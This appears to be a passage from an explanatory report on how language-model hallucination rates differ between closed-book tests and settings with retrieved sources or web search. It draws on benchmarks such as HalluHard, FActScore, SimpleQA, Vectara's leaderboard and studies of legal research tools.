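Models are still usually better off following the passages they are given. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a passage and 94.1% with an unaltered one. About 60% of passages would have to be wrong before retrieval lowered its accuracy, assuming it followed wrong passages as often as in this experiment and answered correctly despite a wrong passage only when it already knew the answer. Few real collections are likely to have that many wrong passages. The harm from wrong passages falls mainly on questions the model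 could have answered without retrieval.

When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each prompt, GPT-4o followed a wrong passage less often (38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%), but its accuracy with a correct passage also fell, from 94.1% to 92.2%. Choosing between the answers given with and without the passage by comparing their probabilities also helped.

### Newer models and the effect of instructions

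Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones also tend to follow wrong text. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, most about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In many of these cases the model had no correct answer stored, since accuracy without the added sentence ranged from 46% for Gemini to 62% for GPT-5.5. However, when the prompt quoted GPT-5.5's earlier answer and then contradicted it, the model gave up correct answers about as often as wrong ones (98.2% and 98.3%).

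These rates are higher than in ClashEval, but this does not show that models have become more likely to accept false information, because the two studies used different material. This study supplied a short, flat assertion, whereas ClashEval altered one value in a real passage, and many of its altered values were implausible.

When they had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, GPT-5.5 and Claude switched to the false answer less often if the subject was well known. GPT-5.5 switched on 94.6% of questions about the least popular subjects and 71.0% of those about the most popular, and Claude's rates were almost the same. Gemini's rate barely changed with popularity.

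Instructions mattered much more. On a sample of 100 questions, all five models in the study followed the document every time when Jeripity Venkata told them to use only the document. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time. A model that often repeats a document's errors may therefore do so partly because of how it interprets its task. A product that instructs a model to stay within its sources, as Vectara's summarization prompt does, loses most of the protection that the model's own knowledge could provide against errors in those sources.

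A model could instead follow the document but warn the user about the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They chose questions in psychology, economics and health that every model could reliably answer unaided, then wrote convincing documents supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer in most cases. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they mentioned a conflict. Gemini and the open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in their explanation to the user.

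In a second experiment, on realistic writing tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Users need these warnings most when errors are plausible, because they are least likely to spot those errors themselves. A strict faithfulness check could count such a warning as a hallucination, because the information in it comes from outside the document.

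### Misgrounded claims

A citation implies that the source supports the statement. This can be false even when the statement is true and the source is real. Such an error can occur only when a model gives citations. For example, if a model answers that Rybovalov was born in Simferopol and cites a page that gives only his date of birth, the answer is correct but misgrounded.

Misgrounded claims are easy to miss because the link leads to a real page on the right subject. Fan and colleagues' annotators needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims because they had to understand the cited papers first. An automated judge that uses only search-result snippets can reject a supported claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote that the snippet leaves out, or accept a false claim when the snippet is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues' judge therefore downloads the full text, including PDFs,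 and reads the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words.

One study suggests that misgrounding is common because paper titles appear all over the web, while the papers' details usually appear only in the papers themselves. A model may therefore recall that a paper exists without recalling what it found. Retrieval ought to help by supplying the text, but the study found that misgrounded claims remained much more common than faulty references even with web search.

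### Does a failed search count as a hallucination?

Fan and colleagues do not count retrieving irrelevant documents as hallucination, because it depends on a different ability. They consider only whether the model's stored knowledge or its prompt supports what it wrote. If a search returns a page about the wrong person named Rybovalov and the model accurately repeats that person's birthplace, it has not hallucinated, but if the search finds nothing and the model invents a city, it still has.

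Joren and colleagues would count both answers as hallucinations, since both are wrong. Someone evaluating a whole product, such as a legal research tool, has good reason to do the same, because the user gets a false answer either way and usually cannot tell which component failed.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Let $S$ be the share of questions with sufficient context, and let $w_s$ and $w_i$ be the shares of wrong answers with sufficient and insufficient context. The product's overall error rate is

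$$W = S\,w_s + (1-S)\,w_i$$

In Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled set, 54.8% of the contexts were sufficient to answer the question. At that share, the overall error rate is about 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 14% for GPT-4o. With sufficient context alone, Claude's error rate was 3.2% and GPT-4o's was 12.7%. If a better search engine raised the share of sufficient contexts to 90%, and each model's error rates with sufficient and insufficient context stayed the same, Claude's overall rate would fall to about 7% and GPT-4o's only to 13%.

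The samples are too small to settle which model is better, but the calculation shows why one overall rate is a poor guide to what needs fixing. With these figures, better retrieval would help Claude much more than GPT-4o, which made errors nearly as often when the prompt contained the answer as when it didn't. If evaluators publish $S$, $w_s$ and $w_i$ separately, readers can see this difference and still calculate the overall rate.

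## The same models with web search on and off

The best way to measure how access to sources affects a model's hallucination rate is to ask it the same questions with web search on and off, and score both sets of answers the same way. Any difference between the two rates then can't be due to the task, judge or formula. GPT-5's rates on Vectara's leaderboard and AA-Omniscience don't allow this comparison, because the two tests differ in all three as well as in access to sources.

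Turning search on still changes several things at once. The model can read pages it could not read before, but it also has to decide when to search, and it may write a different kind of answer. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having a search tool, including when the model does not use it. It may also slightly overstate the benefit of search, because many judges check claims by searching the same web as the model. If both find the same mistaken page, the judge will accept the mistake.

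### Biographies and other long answers

In 2025, OpenAI compared its GPT-5 models with browsing on and off in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The charts cover two tests of long answers, FActScore and LongFact, in which a judge splits each answer into factual claims and checks each one. In FActScore, the model writes biographies. LongFact has one set of questions about concepts and another about particular objects.

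On FActScore, the rates range from 3.7% to 37.7% without browsing and from 1.0% to 5.7% with it. The first range covers seven models and the second only five, because the chart with browsing omits GPT-4o and gpt-5-main (the GPT-5 model that answers without extended reasoning). The table pairs the results for the five models in both charts, on the assumption that the bars in each chart follow the order of its legend, read down the columns.

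| Model | FActScore, off → on | LongFact concepts, off → on | LongFact objects, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% → 1.0% | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% → 1.0% | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% → 2.1% | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% |
| o3 | 24.2% → 5.7% | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% → 5.1% | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% |

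The pairing fits OpenAI's PersonQA results, where o4-mini also had a higher closed-book rate than o3.

Browsing cut the FActScore rate by about three-quarters for four of the models and by 86% for o4-mini. The rate fell by almost 33 percentage points for o4-mini but by under 3 for gpt-5-thinking, which made few errors even without browsing. Browsing also put o4-mini slightly ahead of o3. A plausible reason is that o4-mini, the smaller model, stores fewer details about people but reads a web page about as well.

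The LongFact columns show that closed-book rates can be low. Five of the seven models had rates between 0.8% and 1.1% on the concept questions without browsing. If the bars follow the legend, GPT-4o was one of them, at 0.9%. The same model had a rate of 5.6% on biographies and got 61% of SimpleQA's questions wrong, also without sources. The LongFact topics are well documented, and a model writing a long answer can choose which facts to include, which it can't do on SimpleQA.

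Even when only about 1% of claims are false, many long answers can contain an error, because each answer makes many claims. If an answer makes 50 claims and each has an independent 1.1% chance of being false, about 42% of answers will contain at least one error. So gpt-5-thinking's rate of 1.1% per claim on LongFact doesn't make it as reliable there as GPT-5 was on Vectara's leaderboard, where 1.4% of whole summaries had a problem.

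Hallucination rates on the concept questions were already low without search, and o4-mini's rose from 2.3% to 3.1% with it. The charts don't show the number of claims behind each rate, so the increase could be due to chance. Browsing could also have led the model to add more specific details, with more opportunities for error.

### Short questions with search

Search makes the biggest difference on short factual questions. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly from memory. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o Search Preview, a version built for web search, reached 90%, and GPT-5-thinking with search reached 95.1%. The search version of GPT-4o was therefore wrong on at most 10% of the questions, or fewer if it abstained on any, compared with 61% for GPT-4o from memory.

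This comparison is looser than the ones in OpenAI's charts because the search version is a separate model rather than GPT-4o with a setting changed. OpenAI has also published SimpleQA's questions and answers, so a model with search could find the published answers. But neither problem seems large enough to explain a jump of more than 50 points. Most of the answers are short facts found on Wikipedia, so one good search is often enough to find them.

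About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are flawed, so 95.1% is close to the highest possible score. Fan and colleagues concluded that the test had little room left to measure improvement in models with search, and they designed HalluHard to stay difficult for such models.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard starts from 950 questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. It uses only papers published by the end of 2023 and guidelines available before 2023, so that models would probably have seen them in training. One of the questions on research papers is how survival analysis, a family of statistical methods, deals with patients whose outcome nobody observed. The medical questions, such as one about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer, resemble written exam questions.

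A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three answers. Every question outside programming includes an instruction to cite a source beside each factual claim. To save money, the researchers ran 100 of the 250 questions in each of these three subjects.

An automated judge based on GPT-5-mini then checks a sample of the claims that cite a source and attribute something to it. It runs up to five rounds of web search for each claim and stops once it has enough evidence. SAFE, the method released with LongFact, also runs several searches but reads only search-result snippets.

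Fan and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with their human annotators on whether a source supported a claim 82% of the time, and the new judge did so 88% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so the new judge is not far from the practical limit. The researchers didn't report a similar check for medicine.

The judge's instructions for legal questions are strict, and the researchers describe those for research and medicine as similar. The judge must fail a claim if the source supports only part of it. It must also fail a reference if any detail is wrong, even when the intended source is obvious, so a real source cited with the wrong year counts as a hallucination. Rules like these must account for part of HalluHard's high rates, but the same rules apply with search on and off.

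### What search changed on HalluHard

Only two models have results in both conditions. The judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search in their developers' interfaces. The table gives the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

| | Claude Opus 4.5, off → on | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
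| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average, including law | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by a little under a third. The averages include the legal questions, on which search helped Opus only moderately and did not help GPT-5.2 at all.

Opus also did better than GPT-5.2 when both could search, even though GPT-5.2 had the lowest average of the 15 configurations that ran without search (GPT-5-nano had the highest, at 85.1%). At least for these subjects and search tools, someone using the closed-book results to choose between the two for a product with search would have picked the worse one.

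The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the 30% as the share of cases in which Opus with search produces incorrect information. Outside programming, the rate also includes true claims with the wrong citation, so the share of false claims could be much lower.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

On research questions, web search removed most of the faulty references but reduced unsupported content less. The share of claims with unsupported content, whether or not the reference was also faulty, fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

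The table counts each claim only once, with the misgrounded claims separate from those with a faulty reference.

| Share of claims on research questions | Supported | Misgrounded | Faulty reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, search off | 16.0% | 45.4% | 38.6% |
| Opus 4.5, search on | 70.4% | 22.6% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.2, search off | 24.7% | 47.2% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.2, search on | 47.4% | 46.2% | 6.4% |

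Web search nearly doubled GPT-5.2's supported claims, and the whole gain matches the drop in faulty references. Its misgrounded share barely changed, while Opus's fell by half. GPT-5.2's remaining errors also became harder for users to notice, because almost all of its references now lead to real sources.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differ because of the sources they cited. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, which are ordinary web pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from links in their search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore have described papers from their abstracts or from memory, while the judge could read the full text.

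If so, part of Opus's advantage comes from choosing sources that are easy to open rather than reading more carefully. An encyclopedia article may be good enough for a general question about survival analysis, but a researcher would often want the original paper. A search tool that opened PDFs might help GPT-5.2 more than Opus, but nobody has reported testing this on HalluHard.

### Invented functions

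The judge checks programming responses differently, because code rarely comes with citations. It reads each response as a whole and fails it for any one of three mistakes: installing a package that doesn't exist, importing something that a package doesn't contain, or using a function or option that doesn't exist. For example, a model might call `pandas.read_jsonl`, which sounds like a function in the data library pandas but isn't one.

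GPT-5.2 failed half as often with search. Opus's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, or about 20 more failures in 600 responses. A difference of that size could easily be chance even if the responses were independent, and responses from the same conversation are not, so the estimate is even less certain. About 13 of the 20 extra failures were in Elixir, a less common programming language, while the rate for R didn't change. Search appears to have given Opus no measurable benefit here. Opus may seldom have searched while writing code, but we can't confirm that from the published rates.

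Programming was also an exception in how hallucination rates changed during a conversation. Rates rose from one turn to the next in the three subjects with citations, which the researchers attribute to models building on their own earlier mistakes, but fell in programming. Programming conversations typically began with a request to build something and moved on to fixing a single function, which gave the models less opportunity to make things up.

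### Large differences with search off

Closed-book rates also vary widely for a single model. GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 87.3% on HalluHard's research questions. On OpenAI's chart, its rates without browsing were 1.1% for LongFact's concept questions and 3.7% for biographies. All three figures are for long answers written without source text and scored claim by claim. The 86-point gap between the highest and lowest rates is larger than any effect of search in the OpenAI or HalluHard results.

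Several things contribute to it. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with few citations. The model must also recall a source for each claim, and the judge rejects claims that are only partly supported. LongFact's topics are easy to find on the web, and the model can answer correctly without recalling a source. Fan and colleagues likewise say that models hallucinate most about little-known facts and in detailed claims with citations. They consider the citation problem easier to fix, through better retrieval and more careful reading of the sources. They expect the problem with little-known facts to last because new ones will keep appearing.

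### Search changes what a model writes

Search can lower a model's hallucination rate without reducing its number of errors, because it can also lead the model to write more. If a model makes four claims without search and gets half of them wrong, then makes ten with search and gets 30% wrong, its hallucination rate falls but its false claims increase from two to three. HalluHard samples up to five claims from each answer. This keeps the rates comparable between models whose answers differ in length, but the rates don't measure the total number of errors in an answer.

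HalluHard also can't show whether search makes models less willing to say "I don't know," because the judge doesn't count abstentions as hallucinations and the instructions for picking out claims skip expressions of uncertainty. But Joren and colleagues found that several models abstained less when given retrieved passages, even when the passages lacked the answer. If a model used to decline a question and now answers it from a poor web page, it has become less safe on that question, even if its average hallucination rate falls.

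Audits of chatbots can detect some of these changes in behavior because the auditors score the whole answer. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The scores covered accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether information was up to date, consistency between days, and balance on political subjects.

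The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the false claim at the center of some of the more sensitive questions. Their mistakes were often about time or place. Some gave an old figure as current or missed a policy change, and several described rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they covered all four nations. In a few cases the answers were plainly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

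Search should help most with outdated information, so these mistakes are a reason not to assume that a deployed chatbot will always find the current page. But an audit of finished answers can't identify the cause. A chatbot that gives last year's benefit rate may have relied on its training data or accurately repeated an old page it found. The errors about the four nations are even harder to trace, since an accurate page about England can still be the wrong one for someone in Scotland.

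Daily repetition is also useful because search results change from day to day, so a product with search can give different answers even when its model hasn't changed. A benchmark that uses each question only once can't detect this. Full Fact's 22 questions are too few for a reliable hallucination rate, but they are well suited to finding answers that change when they shouldn't.

### Which condition is closer to real use?

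Developers now train their models to use search, and people commonly use them in products that have it. One criticism of closed-book tests is that they take away a tool the model is supposed to use, so the resulting rate is a poor guide to what users see. OpenAI's biography results support this to a degree, since someone who judged o4-mini by its closed-book rate of 37.7% would badly overestimate its errors in a product where it could browse.

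Even with search on, HalluHard's judge found invented packages or functions in 16% of GPT-5.2's programming responses and 29% of Opus's. Missing citations can't explain these errors. The results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported by The Decoder, that language models no longer hallucinate.

The argument for closed-book tests is that a model can't look up everything it writes. An agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, may write hundreds of lines of code and make many small assumptions. Checking each one would be slow and expensive, so most will come from parametric knowledge. A model that is confident in a false memory also has no reason to search.

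A simple calculation shows when this matters. Let $u$ be the share of statements that a model looks up, and $R_{\text{on}}$ and $R_{\text{off}}$ its hallucination rates for statements it does and doesn't look up. Its overall rate is

$$R = u\,R_{\text{on}} + (1-u)\,R_{\text{off}}$$

Suppose a model looks up 80% of its statements, and the FActScore figures roughly match its error rates with and without browsing. For o4-mini, the overall rate would then be about 11.6%, more than double its rate with browsing, and nearly two-thirds of the errors would come from the 20% of statements it didn't check. For gpt-5-thinking, the overall rate would be about 1.5%. The closed-book rate therefore matters much more for a model that guesses often than for one that seldom does.

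The calculation assumes that the model chooses what to look up at random. A model that could identify its less reliable memories would do better by using its searches on those. Fan and colleagues therefore call for models that better detect their own uncertainty and search when a question depends on little-known facts. A closed-book test that gives credit for abstaining measures part of this ability, because a model that declines to answer from memory has identified a question it should look up.

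## Legal questions in both settings

Law is a useful case study because researchers have tested language models on legal questions closed-book, with specialist retrieval and with general web search. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal AI, cites two of the best-known results together. Commercial research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. These figures come from separate studies, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of retrieval.

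### Recalling court cases from memory

The 58% comes from *Large Legal Fictions*, in which Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled cases from the US federal district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They asked four models direct questions about these cases. The simplest asked whether a case existed, and harder ones asked what the court had decided or how the case related to another precedent. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it conflicted with the legal facts.

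GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 58%, and Meta's Llama 2 had the highest, 88%. GPT-3.5's was 69%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review of the evidence for lawyers. All four models tested, including Google's PaLM 2, are obsolete, so these rates don't describe current models.

The pattern in these rates is more likely to still hold, because it matches what other researchers have found about rare facts. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases and on those from better-known jurisdictions. They made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. LLRX also describes *Place Matters*, a 2025 study by Curran and colleagues that set the same legal scenarios in different cities. The hallucination rates were 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

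Random sampling therefore makes the test hard, since few people write about a typical district court case. Models can hallucinate much less often when they choose which cases to cite. In an experiment in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of the legal citations they produced, compared with the 69% above. The two rates measure different things, but the choice of cases probably explains part of the difference, since GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 citations.

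GPT-4o models from mid-2024 lowered the rate to 1.23%, even though they cited less famous cases. More recent models have higher rates again, and *Commit or Abstain?* notes that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o version. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which gives lawyers more to check.

### Research products with retrieval

The 17% to 33% comes from Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, which a law journal published in 2025. They tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two products from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Their 202 questions were of four types:

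- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation
- 70 questions where the answer depends on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law
- 30 factual recall questions, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions based on a false premise

The researchers registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones the products got wrong. They scored every response by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or was misgrounded, and they counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Another grader independently scored 48 of the responses and agreed with the original verdicts 85.4% of the time.

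This definition is much broader than the one used in some marketing. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", a claim that Magesh and colleagues consider true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

It also differs from a faithfulness check. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about tax court deadlines. A faithfulness check would pass an accurate description of that case, but the description would still be misgrounded because the case does not apply to the question.

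The table gives the results. GPT-4's 43% comes from LLRX's account of the study. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete responses.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
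| GPT-4 without retrieval | | | 43% | at least 43% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at the same rate, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, so it often found nothing relevant. When it gave a complete response, that response was wrong or misgrounded almost half the time.

Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors. The two products also tended to fail at different steps. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. In one case, Westlaw cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court had decided. Better retrieval would not have prevented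 this error, because Westlaw had already found the right case.

### Why one rate can't be subtracted from the other

Subtracting Lexis+ AI's 17% from the 58% that Dahl and colleagues found for GPT-4 suggests that retrieval removes 41 points of hallucination. But GPT-4 had no retrieval in either study, and its rate still fell from 58% to 43%. The apparent benefit therefore has two parts:

$$58-17 = (58-43) + (43-17) = 15 + 26$$

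The first 15 points have nothing to do with retrieval. For Westlaw, they are most of the apparent benefit:

$$58-33 = (58-43) + (43-33) = 15 + 10$$

The two studies used different questions and different versions of GPT-4. Dahl and colleagues asked about randomly chosen cases, while Magesh and colleagues mostly asked questions that a lawyer might research. Only the 30 factual recall questions in the later study closely resemble the earlier test. The later study's version of GPT-4 was newer, from April 2024.

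The definition of hallucination also changed, which should have raised GPT-4's rate. Magesh and colleagues counted misgrounded answers as well as false ones, and a single false statement was enough to fail a long response. The easier questions and newer model probably lowered the rate by more than 15 points, with the stricter definition offsetting part of the drop.

### What the GPT-4 baseline supports

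In the second study, GPT-4 and the products answered the same questions, and the researchers scored them by the same rules. The comparison is good evidence that the products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did from memory. If the samples are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in hallucination rates is about 17 to 35 percentage points for Lexis+ AI and about 1 to 19 for Westlaw.

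The comparison is weaker evidence about retrieval itself because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters publish little about how their products work, and a product may use a different model, its own instructions and extra checks. Westlaw comes closest to a test of retrieval alone because it appears to run on GPT-4.

The prompt also made GPT-4 more likely to fail. It included the instruction "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary" and asked for case law to support the model's claims. The researchers wanted answers comparable to the products', which give citations. But a model without retrieval has to guess at many of those citations, and this prompt discouraged it from flagging its guesses. A prompt that encouraged abstention might have produced a lower hallucination rate, even without retrieval.

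Abstention also accounts for part of the products' advantage. Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and Magesh and colleagues found that the two tools' answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Only Lexis+ AI combined a low hallucination rate with a high share of accurate answers.

These figures are not estimates of how often the products fail in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose challenging questions. The products have also changed. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests.

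### Newer models with general web search

HalluHard, which scores cited claims over three-turn conversations, reuses many of the same questions. Fan and colleagues took open-ended legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' set and added 50 that a language model generated from past California bar exams.

Search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on the legal questions from 44.8% to 33.0%. The rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning went from 33.5% to 35.6%. Each rate comes from at most 1,500 claims, so GPT-5.2's two-point increase could easily be chance and is best read as no measurable benefit from search.

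Reasoning effort affected GPT-5.2's hallucination rate more than search did. Without search, the rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium (the default) and 25.7% at high. GPT-5.2 hallucinated less without search at the low and high settings than it did with search at the default setting. Opus's rate barely changed with reasoning effort, staying between 44.7% and 46.2%.

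Search may help less with law because many of the questions ask the model to apply a rule rather than look up a fact. In one, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and a witness wants to testify that the mechanic said the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to decide whether the testimony is admissible. It may already know the relevant rule of evidence, and a search is unlikely to find a page that discusses this case. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for Opus's improvement.

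The legal prompt also asked models for the exact page or section of each authority, which gave HalluHard's strict judge more details to reject.

Opus's 33.0% with search is the share of individual claims that failed, while Westlaw's 33% is the share of whole responses with at least one problem, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If each response made five claims and each claim had an independent 33% chance of failing, about 86% of responses would have at least one problem. Real errors cluster, so the true share would be lower, but Opus would still look considerably worse than Westlaw if Fan and colleagues had scored whole responses. Part of that gap would come from the stricter citation rules, so it would not show that Westlaw is the better tool.

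### Newer tests of legal tools

The company Vals AI tested three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack) and ChatGPT in July 2025. According to LLRX, the legal tools scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, compared with 69% for human lawyers. ChatGPT used web search by default, so all four products had access to sources. The result suggests that a specialist database gave little advantage in accuracy over the open web, but the test didn't measure how accurate the same models would be without sources.

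In a randomized trial of 127 law students by Schwarcz and colleagues, students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, had about the same hallucination rate as those who worked without AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval introduced more hallucinations. The two tools differed in more than retrieval, so this comparison has the same weakness as the GPT-4 baseline.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested the same models with different prompts. Adding law to a prompt that already had worked examples lowered the hallucination rate for every model. Overall, the models got 66.9% of their references to precedents wrong, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes, so the need for a source seems to depend heavily on the kind of law.

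Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of retrieval in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They built eight research systems by combining four models with two retrieval methods: BM25, which matches words, and E5, which matches meaning. The systems answered 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 about a civil code in French. The table gives the share of answers that contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

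| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 with BM25 and worse with E5 on both sets of laws. Changing only the retrieval method moved GPT-5's rate on the GDPR questions by 16 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and Westlaw in the 2024 tests. The study had no closed-book condition, so it can't show how much either method helped.

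Whether hallucinations were counted per claim or per answer made an even larger difference. GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per GDPR answer. Only 1.5% of those claims were hallucinations, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one.

Das and colleagues also report a stricter measure that counts only contradicted claims. On the GDPR questions, the share of bad answers for GPT-5 with E5 was 36.2% under the ordinary measure, the second-highest of the eight systems, but 5.3% under the strict one, the lowest. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, however, the strict rate was 16.6%, double the ordinary rate of 8.3%. The strict rate could not be higher if the strict measure only left out unsupported claims, so the two measures must rest on different judgments about the same answers.

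## Comparing figures across the two settings

Grounded and closed-book hallucination rates measure different things, but news reports often treat both as measures of a model's general tendency to make things up. This mistake leads people to rank models wrongly, misjudge progress and choose a model for one job based on a test of another.

### Opposite verdicts on Grok

TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported Vectara's summarization results after GPT-5 came out. Its headline called Grok, xAI's model, "the king of making stuff up". AIgazine later reported results from AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test, and placed Grok models near the top for truthfulness.

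Both articles were based on real figures. On Vectara's original leaderboard, Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 4.8%, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5 at high reasoning. On AA-Omniscience, Grok 4's rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 82.1%. GPT-5 therefore had the lower rate when summarizing a document but the higher rate when answering from memory.

The closed-book formula leaves out correct answers, but this does not explain the reversal. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and GPT-5 the second highest. Grok 4 also had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5, so it gave fewer wrong answers as a share of all questions.

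TechRadar's headline was misleading even about summaries. Dozens of models on Vectara's leaderboard had higher hallucination rates than Grok 4, including OpenAI's o3 at 6.8%. The older Grok 2's rate was lower, at 1.9%.

### Did GPT-5 improve on GPT-4o?

TechRadar also used the summarization results to check OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 hallucinates less than its predecessors. It found GPT-5's rate was just 0.09 percentage points below GPT-4o's 1.49%. Vectara calculated these rates from 831 documents, so the difference is less than one summary. The comparison also depends on GPT-5's reasoning setting. At minimal reasoning, its rate was 4.9%, more than three times GPT-4o's.

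Depending on the closed-book test and the version of GPT-5, the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 can look like a large improvement, almost no change or a slight decline. GPT-4o was wrong on 61% of SimpleQA's questions, and Anand, in a blog post for the company AIMon, gives a rate of 47% for gpt-5-main, the version without extended reasoning. On OpenAI's biography test without browsing, however, gpt-5-main seems to have done slightly worse than GPT-4o, with 6.9% of its claims false compared with 5.6%, assuming the bars in OpenAI's chart follow its legend. The reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, did better than both, at 3.7%.

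New editions of a test cause similar confusion within one setting. GPT-5's hallucination rate on Vectara's summarization test rose from 1.4% to over 10% because Vectara changed the articles and the prompt, and nothing suggests that the model got worse. Most models also score lower on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, and Artificial Analysis warns that this reflects the removal of easy questions rather than any decline in the models. Running old models on the new test avoids this problem. Vectara did this for many models from its original leaderboard, so readers can compare them with newer ones.

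### Using one test to predict the other

Vectara's claim that summarization is a good analogue for overall truthfulness implies that source-grounded results predict closed-book ones. Part of its case for testing summaries is that a detector that could check any answer without a source would itself have to solve the hallucination problem, and would presumably need to be at least as large as the models it checked. This is a good reason to choose a test that supplies a source, but it is not evidence that the results predict what a model does without one.

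Vectara also calls the leaderboard a good indicator of accuracy in retrieval-augmented generation. This claim is more plausible, because the model has text to work from in both cases, but the leaderboard doesn't cover searches that return passages without the answer.

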